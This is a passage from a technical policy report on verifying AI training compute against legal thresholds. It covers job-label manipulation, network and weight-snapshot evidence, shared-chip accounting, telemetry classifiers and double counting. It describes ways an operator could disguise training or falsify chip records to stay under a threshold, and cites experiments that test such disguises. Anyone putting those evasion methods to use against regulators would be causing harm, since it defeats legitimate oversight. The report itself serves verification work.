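The operator controls all the labels described so far. Its administrators write the scripts that match chips to jobs, and they can edit a job's comment afterwards. If an operator assigned 10,000 of the 30,000 chips to a fictitious second model, the reported total would fall from 1.04×10^26 FLOP to 6.9×10^25, below California's threshold.

Relabelling records moves computation from one job's total to another's without removing it. If the chips' counters are truthful and all their records arrive, an inspector can still see that 30,000 chips performed 1.04×10^26 FLOP. The dispute is then about which model that computation trained.

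Even ordinary readings offer some evidence of which chips share a job, because one chip's failure normally stops the whole run. If the training runs of two supposedly separate models stopped and restarted within the same minute several hundred times, an inspector would have good reason to doubt that they were separate. A power cut could stop unrelated jobs together once or twice, but it is unlikely to happen hundreds of times.

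This clue may become weaker as developers get better at handling failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting every chip would take about ten of those minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for training. Their alternative divides the chips into groups of thousands, each holding a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group restarts while the others continue with little delay. This raises useful training time to 80%, but the chips in a run no longer all stop for the same length of time or restart together.

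A stronger case that a label is false requires evidence that the operator cannot easily rewrite. That evidence could come from the traffic between chips, hardware that restricts that traffic, or traces of the model itself.

### Records of which chips exchanged data

Chips training the same model have to exchange results at every step. In Salpekar and colleagues' system, a normal step takes about 20 seconds. Each group of chips processes its own share of the data, and the groups then combine their proposed changes to the parameters. An inspector could start with one chip known to belong to the run, add every chip it exchanged results with, and repeat this for each added chip until the list stopped growing. The list would include the 10,000 relabelled chips regardless of their labels in the job log.

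Operators already collect this kind of information to find faults. For Llama 3, Meta recorded every communication event and how long each group exchange took. Its newer tool collects data from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and determines which ones took part in each exchange, using less than a megabyte of memory per GPU. Meta tested the tool by causing about 1,500 failures in jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time.

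That is a good result for diagnosis, but nobody in the test was trying to fool the tool. The operator runs the software and could delete or alter the data as easily as a job label. Meta's Llama 3 recorder also overwrote old entries, so an inspector who arrived months later would find little unless someone had copied them. Records independent of the operator would have to come from equipment the operator could not secretly alter, such as sealed network cards, and would have to cover every route between servers.

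Traffic records would show that chips had worked together, but not that they were training, because a large model serving customers may also need several chips to exchange results. The records also might not connect one day's job with the next day's, because the second job can load its checkpoint from storage without contacting the chips that ran the first. In Meta's new system, however, a restarted group of chips copies the latest checkpoint directly from chips that are still training. That transfer would connect the replacement chips to the run they had joined.

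### Hardware that enforces declared groups

If the hardware enforced the groups, an inspector would not have to reconstruct them afterwards. The operator would declare which chips belonged to a group, and the hardware would allow those chips to exchange data only with one another. A false job label would then make little difference, because a chip outside the group could not exchange data with chips inside it.

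*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes hardware that could help tie chip records to one job. Each AI chip would have an added processor that monitors its use and checks it against agreed rules. Both would be enclosed so that tampering either leaves visible damage or disables the chip. In the stronger design, the chip's data passes through the added processor, possibly in a modified network card. The processors would need to identify one another and encrypt what they exchange, so that they can apply rules to work spread over many chips.

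If the protection held, an inspector would know the maximum number of chips that could have worked together over the network. With accurate counters, the inspector could also set an upper bound on the group's computation. The inspector still couldn't tell whether the chips had trained one model or several, and a developer could carry a checkpoint from one group to another through storage. The inspector would therefore need to control or record checkpoints as well as network traffic.

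Frequent failures also complicate the idea, because at one failure every 18 minutes, a 100,000-chip group might change members 80 times a day. The operator could declare spare chips in advance, or the hardware could approve replacements automatically and keep a signed log of them. Either would be better than stopping the run until an official approved a new server.

Nobody has deployed such a system at scale. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start serious work. Adding a device to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to disconnect. Changing the chips' built-in software would be faster still, but would depend on the chips' existing,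 limited protection against tampering.

### Traces of the model's weights

A model's parameters, also known as its weights, carry over from one job to the next. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes using them to connect chips to a training run. The method works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses its work and copies the part of the model in its memory. The developer keeps the copy, and the chip stores or signs a hash of it, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy.
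2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and regular checkpoints.
3. An inspector later collects hashes from some of the chips, and the developer has to match each one to a copy of the weights and a transcript.
4. On a separate group of chips that both sides trust, they rerun selected parts of the training and check that each part leads from one checkpoint to approximately the next.

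The copies are made at random times so that a developer can't load a harmless model just before each one. The trusted chips have no connection to the outside world, so the inspector can check the transcript without seeing the data or the weights.

A successful match would show, without relying on job identifiers, that a chip held part of a particular model at a particular stage of training. If chips listed under the fictitious second model contained weights from the main run, the developer would have to explain why. The transcript would also show the total number of training steps across all jobs and restarts.

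The model versions that chips held might help to separate those writing answers for reinforcement learning from those serving customers. A chip that held a series of unfinished versions was probably working for the training run, while one that held the same released version for weeks was more likely serving customers.

The copies are too infrequent to label every usage record. Shavit assumes an average of one copy per chip every ten days, so the 30,000-chip run would produce about 300,000 copies in 100 days, or one for every 240 hourly records. An inspector would still sort most records by their ordinary job labels and use the copies to test whether those labels were true. False labels could be hard to hide, because 10,000 falsely labelled chips would produce about 100,000 copies that contradicted their labels. The inspector would need to examine only a sample of the chips.

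A developer might try to present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known procedure from a short starting number. The inspector can repeat the procedure and compare the results, and partly trained weights would not match. Fine-tuning legitimately starts from a trained model, so its transcript would have to include the earlier training.

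The main obstacle is proving that a transcript is genuine. Training on the same data twice gives slightly different results because of small variations in the hardware, so the inspector must accept an approximate match. A dishonest developer may be able to exploit that tolerance. Researchers have found ways to fool an earlier method for proving who trained a model. Shavit's problem is harder because the developer knows the real training history and may be willing to use more computation on a forgery than it used on the training. He leaves a provably secure and efficient solution to future work.

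Repeating training exactly is possible on a small scale. Salpekar and colleagues do it on single servers to find chips that make silent errors, but they have to turn off several features that make training faster. With their method of restarting one group at a time, the amount of data in each step depends on which groups are working, so a transcript would also have to record every group's absences.

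Shavit also suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, which would make later forgery harder. He acknowledges that this is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because much of the data does not exist at the start. The chips would need new built-in software to find the weights in memory, and different training programs store them in different places. Developers would have to keep transcripts even for small runs, because nobody can tell from a fragment of weights how large a run it came from.

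## How is the use of shared chips divided?

Matching counter readings to jobs is simple when one job has the whole chip. But small jobs can leave much of a chip idle, so providers also let several customers share one. A reading for the whole chip then covers all of those customers' work.

### Sharing one chip

NVIDIA offers three ways to share a data-centre chip, and the counters can separate the users' work in only one of them.

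Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip physically. According to NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU User Guide* (2025), an operator can create up to seven partitions from seven compute slices and eight memory slices. A partition can contain several slices, so two customers could hold three and four compute slices, with half the memory each. Every partition has its own processors and its own path to memory, and suitable monitoring software can read its activity separately. On an A100, NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring tool gives a figure for a partition's utilisation, but its basic management tool shows "N/A".

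Some readings for the whole chip are misleading under MIG. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *MIG Instances Utilization Calculation*, lists readings from an H100 with four partitions. Each partition's compute engine was active about 99% of the time, but the whole-chip reading was 42%. Tensor activity, the better guide to FLOP, was consistent. Its whole-chip reading was 88%, which matches the average of the four partitions weighted by size. The customer with three of the seven slices (43%) had 60 of the 124 processors in use (48%), so an inspector should weight partitions by processors rather than slices.

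Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets up to 48 programs run on the chip at once. The operator can cap the percentage of processors that each program uses, but the programs share memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware. NVIDIA notes that its activity readings do not identify the code responsible. If two customers' programs run together for an hour and tensor activity is 40%, the reading is the same whether they contributed 20 points each or 39 and 1.

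With time slicing, programs take turns on the whole chip. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) explains that every process gets an equal share of time, so a customer who runs three processes gets three times as much as a customer who runs one. Requesting two shares instead of one doesn't give a customer more time. Processes with equal time may still do different amounts of computation, because one may calculate throughout its turn while another waits for data.

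Time slicing also prevents NVIDIA's exporter from matching readings to containers (the packages in which customers' programs run), so it cannot add its usual job label. An example in the documentation for Kubernetes shows two containers on a shared chip reporting the same chip code. Joining the logs by chip and time will therefore match one reading to two jobs.

### Dividing by allocation or by operations

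Suppose tenants A and B share a chip for an hour. The chip's peak speed is 10^15 FLOP per second and, for simplicity, its seven slices are equal.

| | Tenant A | Tenant B | Whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slices | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Utilisation | 60% | 15% | 34% |
| Operations in the hour | 9.3×10^17 FLOP | 3.1×10^17 FLOP | 1.23×10^18 FLOP |
| Share by allocation | 43% | 57% | 100% |
| Share by operations | 75% | 25% | 100% |

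A's share by operations comes from weighting each tenant's utilisation by its slices:

(3 × 60) / (3 × 60 + 4 × 15) = 180 / 240 = 75%

Billing by allocation is sensible, because nobody else could use B's slices while they sat idle. Applying a threshold on training computation requires dividing the chip's total by operations performed, because the threshold covers the computation that went into a model, and idle slices contributed none. Dividing the total by allocation would give A only 5.3×10^17 FLOP, which is 43% too low, and would more than double B's figure. A developer could exploit division by allocation by renting small partitions, running them hard, and leaving the rest of each chip idle under another account.

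Allocation still sets an upper limit on a tenant's computation when the counters can't separate the tenants. A's three slices could have performed at most three sevenths of the chip's peak, or 1.5×10^18 FLOP in the hour. The chip's measured total is lower here, at 1.23×10^18 FLOP, so the measured total is the tighter limit.

### When whole chips change their use

Chip sharing matters little for the largest training runs, which normally use whole servers. MIG turns off the direct links between chips that such runs depend on. NVIDIA's *MIG on DGX Station* says to disable MIG on the newer B300 chip to restore those links. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends MIG mainly for running finished models (inference) for several customers.

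Computation is harder to divide when a cluster's chips move between uses. A developer may use a server to answer customers' questions during the day, train a model at night, and generate answers for reinforcement learning in between. If the developer labels jobs honestly, the allocation log works well for dividing the chips' time among these uses.

Even an accurate job label doesn't show how a chip's work was divided when one program does two kinds of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how serving software adds and removes requests at every step. One copy of a model could therefore write answers for customers and for reinforcement learning on the same chip at the same time, under one job identifier. The best way to divide that work is probably by tokens. If 40% of the tokens processed in an hour were for reinforcement learning, then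 roughly 40% of the operations were too. That percentage would have to come from the developer's request log, because the chip's counters can't distinguish the two uses.

A dishonest operator can misstate how much of a site's computation goes to training. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that says 80% of its computation serves users and 20% trains models, while the entire site is used for one large training run. If that were the 30,000-chip run, the developer would report 2.1×10^25 FLOP of training instead of 1.04×10^26, and would appear far below California's threshold.

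Their proposed remedy is to ignore the labels and follow the data. It relies on the secure hardware described in the previous section, and works roughly like this:

1. Each chip restarts with its memory empty and its operation count at zero.
2. The secure hardware counts the chip's operations as it works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the hardware attaches a list of the operation counts of every chip whose work could have influenced that data.
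4. The receiving chip's hardware merges the list into its own and passes it on with anything the chip sends.

When the finished model left the cluster, it would come with a list of the chips that contributed to it and how much computation each had done. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips already exchange.

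This would suit reinforcement learning fairly well, because the chips that generate answers would join the list as soon as their answers reached the chips that train. But the total could be lower or higher than the legal one. It would omit the work of a chip whose answers were all discarded before it sent any, though the European Commission's rule may well count that work. It would also include work done for customers if a chip had served them before generating training answers, unless somebody restarted the chip in between.

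### Telling training from serving by measurement

Without that hardware, an inspector could look for signs of training in a chip's power draw and memory use. Training repeats a cycle that leaves a pattern in both, whereas serving a finished model takes only forward passes.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well software could recognise that pattern from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was a random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. Given 30 seconds of readings from a run it had not seen, it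 was right in 98.2% of cases about whether the chip was training.

The classifier missed about 1% of training and mistook about 3% of other work for training. If a site had 6,000 chips training and 24,000 serving, a classifier with the same error rates would flag about 5,930 of the training chips and 730 of the serving chips, overstating the number of training chips by 11%. An inspector who knew the error rates could correct for most of this, but only if those rates held for that site's mix of work.

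Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their classifier. Over five rounds they invented 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and retrained the classifier after each round. It became very good at recognising disguises it had been trained on. Its accuracy against new disguises designed without access to the classifier averaged 95%. Training spread over several chips was the easiest to catch, at 99.6% or better, although these tests used no more than eight GPUs. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87% against new disguises that exploited knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. The hardest to detect combined inference with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

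These results assume that the operator has not forged the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data.

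They then tested four disguises that were new to the classifier. It detected three of them at least 99% of the time, but LoRA mixed with inference only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power at each parameter update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, a long delay for a run that already takes months.

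Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, and the inspector records the chip's supply current while it does that work. Software later raises an alarm if the current looks different from the recording. The test used one H200, which was declared to be either serving a small language model or idle.

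The experiment tested the two most relevant kinds of sharing. When training took turns with serving, the software detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. When training ran as a second program beside serving, the software flagged every five-second stretch. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. A busy commercial service, with many models and changing demand, would be a much harder test.

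The method also depends heavily on the first recording. Kimpson found that 18 five-second stretches of training, mixed into the 340 used to set the alarm level, completely hid the hardest case. The software gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would therefore have to make sure that the operator did no training during the recording. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did undeclared work. That work may not be training, and the alarm doesn't measure how much of it there was.

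A meter on a site's main power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In each step of a large training run, which takes about a second, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls with each step. Kimpson and colleagues designed software to detect this pattern and tested it on simulated power data. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise, which greatly varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute stretches. Over a full day, the software still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small training tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result.

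This could expose a site that claimed it only served customers. It would probably not settle Petrie and Aarne's example, because a developer that openly trains one large model on a fifth of its chips would produce a similar rhythm. The inspector would need to know how many chips showed that rhythm, and the experiment tested only whether a large run was present.

All four experiments treat any text generation as inference, so even a perfect classifier would miss the chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning.

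### What a provider can learn without reading a tenant's data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a provider's billing records and basic technical data would probably be enough to recognise large-scale training and total its computation. A provider could not learn what kind of data a tenant trained on, or whether a particular safety test took place, without access to the tenant's code and data. The paper suggests that further research on confidential computing, which uses secure hardware to keep a tenant's work private, could let tenants prove such details without revealing the rest.

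The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used contain no model parameters, training data or code. More detailed measurements may reveal more than an inspector needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 samples, so a much slower probe might be enough while exposing less of a tenant's work.

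## How is double counting avoided?

A total can include the same computation more than once even when every record has the right job label. Several companies may report the same chip-hours. Chips that pass running totals to one another may add the same work repeatedly. If a developer combines two models built from the same base model, the total may include the base model's training twice.

### When several companies report the same chips

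One company may own an AI chip and run the data centre, another may rent out its capacity, and a third may train a model on it. Each has a legitimate reason to log the same hours. For the 30,000-chip run, adding two full reports together would double the total to 2.07×10^26 FLOP, and adding three would triple it to 3.11×10^26 FLOP.

Double counting has hardly come up yet because today's thresholds rely entirely on developers' own reports, as *Flop around and find out* points out. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Erben and colleagues suggest using cloud providers' usage data to check what developers declare. An office that collected both would need a way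 to recognise when they covered the same computation.

The two reports may overlap only partially. Suppose the developer owns 20,000 of the 30,000 chips and rents the other 10,000 from a provider. The developer reports all 30,000 and the provider reports its 10,000. Adding the reports gives 1.38×10^26 FLOP, which counts the rented chips twice. Halving that sum gives 6.9×10^25 FLOP, which is also wrong and falls below California's threshold, so an inspector has to remove the duplicates record by record.

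A chip can do only one hour's work in an hour, so its identity and a time interval together pick out one piece of computation. An inspector can use that pair as a key:

1. Put every report into one format, with each chip's code, the start and end times, and the operations performed.
2. Cut the records at shared time boundaries, such as every ten minutes.
3. Where several records have the same chip and interval, keep one.
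4. Add up the records that remain.

As a formula:

C = the sum, over all distinct pairs of chip and interval, of the operations recorded for that pair

With hourly records, the developer in the example sends 72 million and the provider sends 24 million. All 24 million of the provider's pairs of chip and interval also appear in the developer's report, so removing the duplicates leaves 72 million records and a total of 1.04×10^26 FLOP. The key has to include the interval because one company may sell a chip to another in June, and both companies' records for that chip would then describe real work.

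Without the second step, the method could miss every duplicate. If the provider's records cover 14:00 to 15:00 and the developer's cover 14:20 to 15:20, no two records have the same interval, so the method counts the whole run twice. Cutting the records into shorter pieces fixes this, as long as the chip worked fairly evenly within each record.

Mismatched clocks cause only a small error. Suppose the developer and the provider both log the same 2,400 hours of chip use, but in time zones eight hours apart, and nobody corrects for the difference. The two sets of records still overlap except for eight hours at each end, so the chips seem to have worked for 2,408 hours and the total is 0.3% too high.

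Double counting is much harder to avoid when records lack chip codes. A reseller's invoice may list only the number of chip-hours, and a tenant's software may record a code for its virtual machine instead of the chip's own. The inspector then has to use contracts to find the hours that one company rented from another, and subtract them from the total. Companies that don't want to reveal their chips' codes could scramble them, but they would all have to use the same method so that records of the same chip still match.

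When tenants share a chip, removing apparent duplicates can delete real work. Two tenants on separate partitions have records with the same chip and hour, but the records describe different work. In the earlier example of tenants A and B, deleting B's record as a duplicate would omit a quarter of the chip's computation. The key therefore also needs a partition code. With time slicing, two tenants' records may both contain the reading for the whole chip, in which case one is a duplicate. The inspector has to know how the operator shared the chip before deciding what to delete.

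The copies may also disagree. Always keeping the larger figure as a precaution would inflate the total. If each company's readings had independent random errors of about 5%, the larger of each pair would be nearly 3% too high on average, enough to push a run of 9.8×10^25 FLOP over California's threshold. It would be better to use one company's readings throughout and the other's as a check. It is probably simplest to make the company that operates the chips responsible for the count, since it can see all of them, and to use every other report to check that count.

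A dishonest operator could exploit the removal of duplicates by giving two chips the same code. If the 30,000 chips used only 15,000 codes, the inspector would count only half of the computation, or 5.2×10^25 FLOP. Having each chip sign its records with its own secret key would prevent this. Until chips can do this, an inspector could compare the number of codes with the number of chips in the building.

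### When chips pass totals to one another

Matching records by chip and interval requires somebody to collect them all, and it relies on job labels to show which records belong to the run. Petrie and Aarne propose a counting method that would need neither the full collection nor the labels. Secure hardware would attach a list of operation counts to any data a chip sends. But chips in a training run constantly send data back and forth, so a chip could easily count the same work again each time its count arrived with the data.

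Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate count for every source. Write n_i(s) for the highest count from source s that has reached chip i, with zero for any source not yet on the list. The steps outlined in the previous section then become four exact rules:

1. **Start.** After a restart, the secure processor beside the chip creates a new session number for it and sets the chip's own count, n_i(i), to 0.
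2. **Work.** When the chip performs f operations, n_i(i) becomes n_i(i) + f.
3. **Send.** The processor puts the chip's whole list in front of any data that leaves the chip.
4. **Receive.** When data arrives with a list m, n_i(s) becomes max(n_i(s), m(s)) for every source s.

The total computation that could have influenced the data on chip i is the sum over sources:

C_i = Σ_s n_i(s)

The fourth rule prevents double counting. A source's count only increases, so if two different values arrive, the larger is more recent and already includes the smaller. Some distributed databases count events the same way when many machines record them at once.

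Petrie and Aarne use an example with two chips to illustrate double counting. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The table compares their method with a single running tally, in which each chip adds the total it receives to its own.

| Event | Tally on A | Tally on B | List on A | List on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | 2,000 | 0 | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
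| A sends data to B | 2,000 | 2,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | 2,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends data to A | 5,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The running tally on chip A ends at 5,000 because A added its own 2,000 operations twice. A's list adds up to the correct total of 3,000.

If two chips exchanged tallies at every training step and each added the other's to its own, both tallies would double with every exchange after the first, even if the chips did no further work. After 21 exchanges, which would take seven minutes at 20 seconds per step, each tally would be more than a million times too high.

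#### Restarts and storage

A chip needs a new session number after a restart because restarting sets its count back to zero. Suppose a chip performs 5×10^20 operations, restarts, and performs another 3×10^20. If it kept its old session number, other chips would compare the two counts and keep only the larger, 5×10^20. With a new session number, the two counts are listed separately and add up to 8×10^20.

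The way an operator restarts a run after a crash also affects whether the total includes the lost work. The chips' counts still include it if the operator reloads the last checkpoint without turning the chips off. If the operator turns them all off, the total leaves out the lost work, because the checkpoint's list only covers work done before the software saved it. Two honest developers with the same crashes could therefore report slightly different totals.

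Each line on the list takes 28 bytes, with 16 for the session number and 12 for the count, so Petrie and Aarne estimate roughly 30 megabytes for a million sources. Twelve bytes is more than enough for the count, but an ordinary 8-byte counter would overflow after 13 hours in the 30,000-chip run.

The list for that run would take less than a megabyte if each chip had one session. But if the operator turned every chip off after each of about nine interruptions a day, the list would grow to 27 million sessions, or about 760 megabytes, in 100 days. Chips in the same server may exchange data many times a second, so attaching such a large list to every message would be impractical. The operator could avoid most of this growth by turning off only chips that were joining from another job.

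Petrie and Aarne also suggest letting intermediate machines summarise the counts of whole groups of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which several chips share one secure enclosure and one added processor. With eight chips to an enclosure, the list for the 30,000-chip run would shrink to 3,750 lines. Each group would have to appear under a single number in every list, because a chip that received one list showing the group and another showing its members would count the same work twice.

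During a long transfer, a chip may send its list and then keep working while the rest of the data streams out, so the later data could depend on operations missing from the list. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the transfer if the chip used it up. An allowance of one second's work per chip would add about 1.2×10^19 FLOP across the 30,000 chips, roughly a ten-millionth of the total. The extra doesn't build up over repeated transfers, because the receiving chip keeps the larger of the two counts instead of adding them.

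#### Combining saved files

A large model usually leaves the cluster as many files, and each would come with a signed list of counts. An inspector should merge the lists, keeping the larger count for each source, before adding the counts up. If eight chips each saved an eighth of the model, every file's list would cover nearly the whole run, so adding the eight totals would give about 8.3×10^26 FLOP for a run of 1.04×10^26.

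Secrecy can make double counting harder to avoid. Petrie and colleagues want the hardware to certify that a model took less than a stated amount of computation without revealing the exact amount, which would suit a developer who had to prove compliance to a rival country. But if a developer releases only a total, nobody can tell how much it overlaps with another total. The secure processors would have to keep the detailed lists and merge them themselves.

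#### Where the count departs from the legal total

The method counts everything that could have influenced a result, however slightly. Suppose two companies each train a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and both use the same rented service to filter their training text. The first company's text arrives with its list, and the service's chips merge that list into their own. The list they send with the second company's filtered text then includes the first company's computation. The same happens in the other direction, so both runs end with totals near 1.2×10^26 FLOP, above California's threshold, although neither model gained anything from the other.

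The companies could prevent this by using separate copies of the service, or the provider could restart its chips between customers. A monitoring program that receives data from both runs and sends nothing back is also safe, because it cannot join them. Small replies, such as quality scores, could perhaps enter a run without a list, since Petrie and Aarne would allow limited amounts of unexplained outside data if the hardware logged how much came in, and would delay or audit larger amounts. These precautions are workable, but a developer that forgot them could not correct the total afterwards, because a merged list doesn't show how much each source contributed.

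Teaching a small model to imitate a large one causes a similar mismatch. If the large model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the small model's list included those usage records, the small model's total would start at 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission excludes the large model's training from the small model's total. An inspector could subtract it, but only after learning which records came from the large model's training.

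As with discarded answers in reinforcement learning, the method misses any work whose output a chip never sent. How much it misses depends on how the developer arranges the work. Take the Commission's example of a developer that generates 100 samples, all of which count, and keeps the best ten:

- If 100 chips write one sample each and send them all to another chip for scoring, the list includes all 100.
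- If ten chips write ten samples each and send only their best, the list again includes all 100, because each chip's count covers everything since its last restart.
- If 100 chips write and score one sample each, and 90 of them send nothing, the list includes only ten.

A developer that wanted a low total could choose the third arrangement and restart the silent chips before using them again. The sum of every chip's usage records would still include the work of those chips, so an inspector should collect the records even if the lists worked perfectly.

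### When models share an ancestor

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7×10^25 FLOP and makes two copies. It trains one copy further on code and the other on medical text, using 10^25 FLOP for each. It then merges the copies by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation.

Each copy has a correct total of 8×10^25 FLOP, so adding the two totals gives 1.6×10^26. But the developer trained the base only once, and the chips performed

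7×10^25 + 10^25 + 10^25 = 9×10^25 FLOP

The double-counted total is above California's threshold, while the correct total is below it. If every number were ten times smaller, the same would be true of the EU threshold. The error also grows with the number of copies. For k copies of a base model that took B FLOP to train, each with u FLOP of further training, the correct total is B + ku, but adding the copies' totals gives k(B + u). For ten copies of this base, the correct total would be 1.7×10^26 FLOP, and the double-counted total would be 8×10^26.

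#### The Commission's rule and the experts' advice

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the computation used to train any parameters that a developer merges or builds into a model, but do not specify how to count a base that the combined models share. Counting it once seems the only sensible reading, since the AI Act's threshold applies to computation used in training and the chips trained the base only once. But a developer that added up the totals in its own files would get 1.6×10^26 and could believe it had followed the rule.

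Erben and colleagues advise counting a shared base once and then adding the computation unique to each copy, which gives 9×10^25. They apply the same principle to a developer that averages several checkpoints from one run. Each checkpoint includes all the training before it, so only the training since the previous checkpoint should count. For ten evenly spaced checkpoints from the 30,000-chip run, adding the checkpoints' totals would give 5.5 times the true figure.

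They are partly concerned that a rule could discourage a useful technique. A merged model is generally less capable than a single model trained with the same total computation, so a high total for a merged model would overstate what it can do. *MeMo* (2026) describes a language model trained to act as a memory for another. To add a second batch of material, the researchers could train a separate copy on the new batch and merge the two, or retrain the model on both batches together. Merging brought the cumulative computation to about 48 GPU-hours, compared with 72 for retraining, but the merged model was 11% or 19% less accurate, depending on which model used the memory.

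Those figures leave out the training of the base model, an existing model with 14 billion parameters. That is reasonable for comparing two methods that start from the same model, but a regulator could not use the figures as totals. The 72 GPU-hours include about 24 spent on the first version, which retraining replaced. Erben and colleagues would exclude discarded branches, so under their approach the retrained model's total would probably be 48 GPU-hours plus the base model's training, the same as the merged model's.

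#### The maximum instead of the sum

Erben and colleagues take a different approach to "bootstrapped" models, which a developer assembles from existing models or starts from existing parameters. Their example is a mixture of experts, a model made of several smaller networks, only some of which process each token. If a developer builds one from ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues recommend using the largest ingredient's total, 10^25, instead of the sum, 10^26. They reason that combining existing models mostly uses abilities the models already have and does not necessarily create new ones.

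The Commission did not adopt this exception. Its rule on incorporating existing parameters appears to cover all ten models, which gives 10^26. The table compares the results, assuming the Commission would count a shared ancestor once.

| How the developer made the model | Adding the ingredients' totals | Experts' advice | Commission's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged two copies of a 7×10^25 base, each with 10^25 more | 1.6×10^26 | 9×10^25 | 9×10^25 |
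| Averaged ten evenly spaced checkpoints from the 30,000-chip run | 5.7×10^26 | 1.04×10^26 | 1.04×10^26 |
| Built ten unrelated models of 10^25 each into a mixture of experts | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |

Erben and colleagues concede that, under their approach, a developer could hide computation by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. One model of 9.9×10^24 FLOP and nine of 9.8×10^24 would have an official total of 9.9×10^24, just under the EU threshold, although the chips had performed almost ten times as much. The researchers had seen no evidence that developers would do this widely or that it would save computation. They recommend the maximum for practicality and say that regulators may have to switch to the sum if developers exploit this weakness.

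Using the maximum is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their advice. If a developer merges two unrelated models that each took 8×10^24 FLOP to train, the models share no computation, so the total is 1.6×10^25 FLOP. If it combines the same two models in a mixture of experts, the total is 8×10^24 FLOP. Only the merged model is above the EU threshold, although the same training went into both. The Commission's rule is stricter on developers that combine old models, but it is harder to game and much easier to apply to usage records, since the records show what computation the chips did, not how much it helped the model.

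Before the Commission published its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warned in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the AI Act did not make clear whether a developer that reused a model below the threshold had to count that model's training. They proposed that regulators adjust for reuse, which they said could reduce the computation needed by up to about ten times. The adjusted figure would estimate the computation needed to train the new model from scratch, which is closer to a measure of capability. Usage records could not supply that estimate. A regulator that used it should not also add the computation actually spent on the reused model, because that would count the reused model's contribution twice.

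#### When another company trained the base

If one company modifies another's model, the EU uses the base model's computation only to set a limit and doesn't count it as part of the modification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifying company takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For the 7×10^25 FLOP base, a third is 2.3×10^25 FLOP. A company that made and merged the two copies would have used 2×10^25 FLOP and stayed below the limit, but a third copy would bring the total to 3×10^25 FLOP and exceed it.

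The company may neither know nor be able to estimate how much computation the base took. In that case, if the base is a model with systemic risk, the European Commission replaces the limit with a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Even one of the two copies would exceed that. Whether the same work makes a company responsible for the model could therefore depend on whether the base's developer had disclosed how much computation the base took.

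#### Finding the shared base in the records

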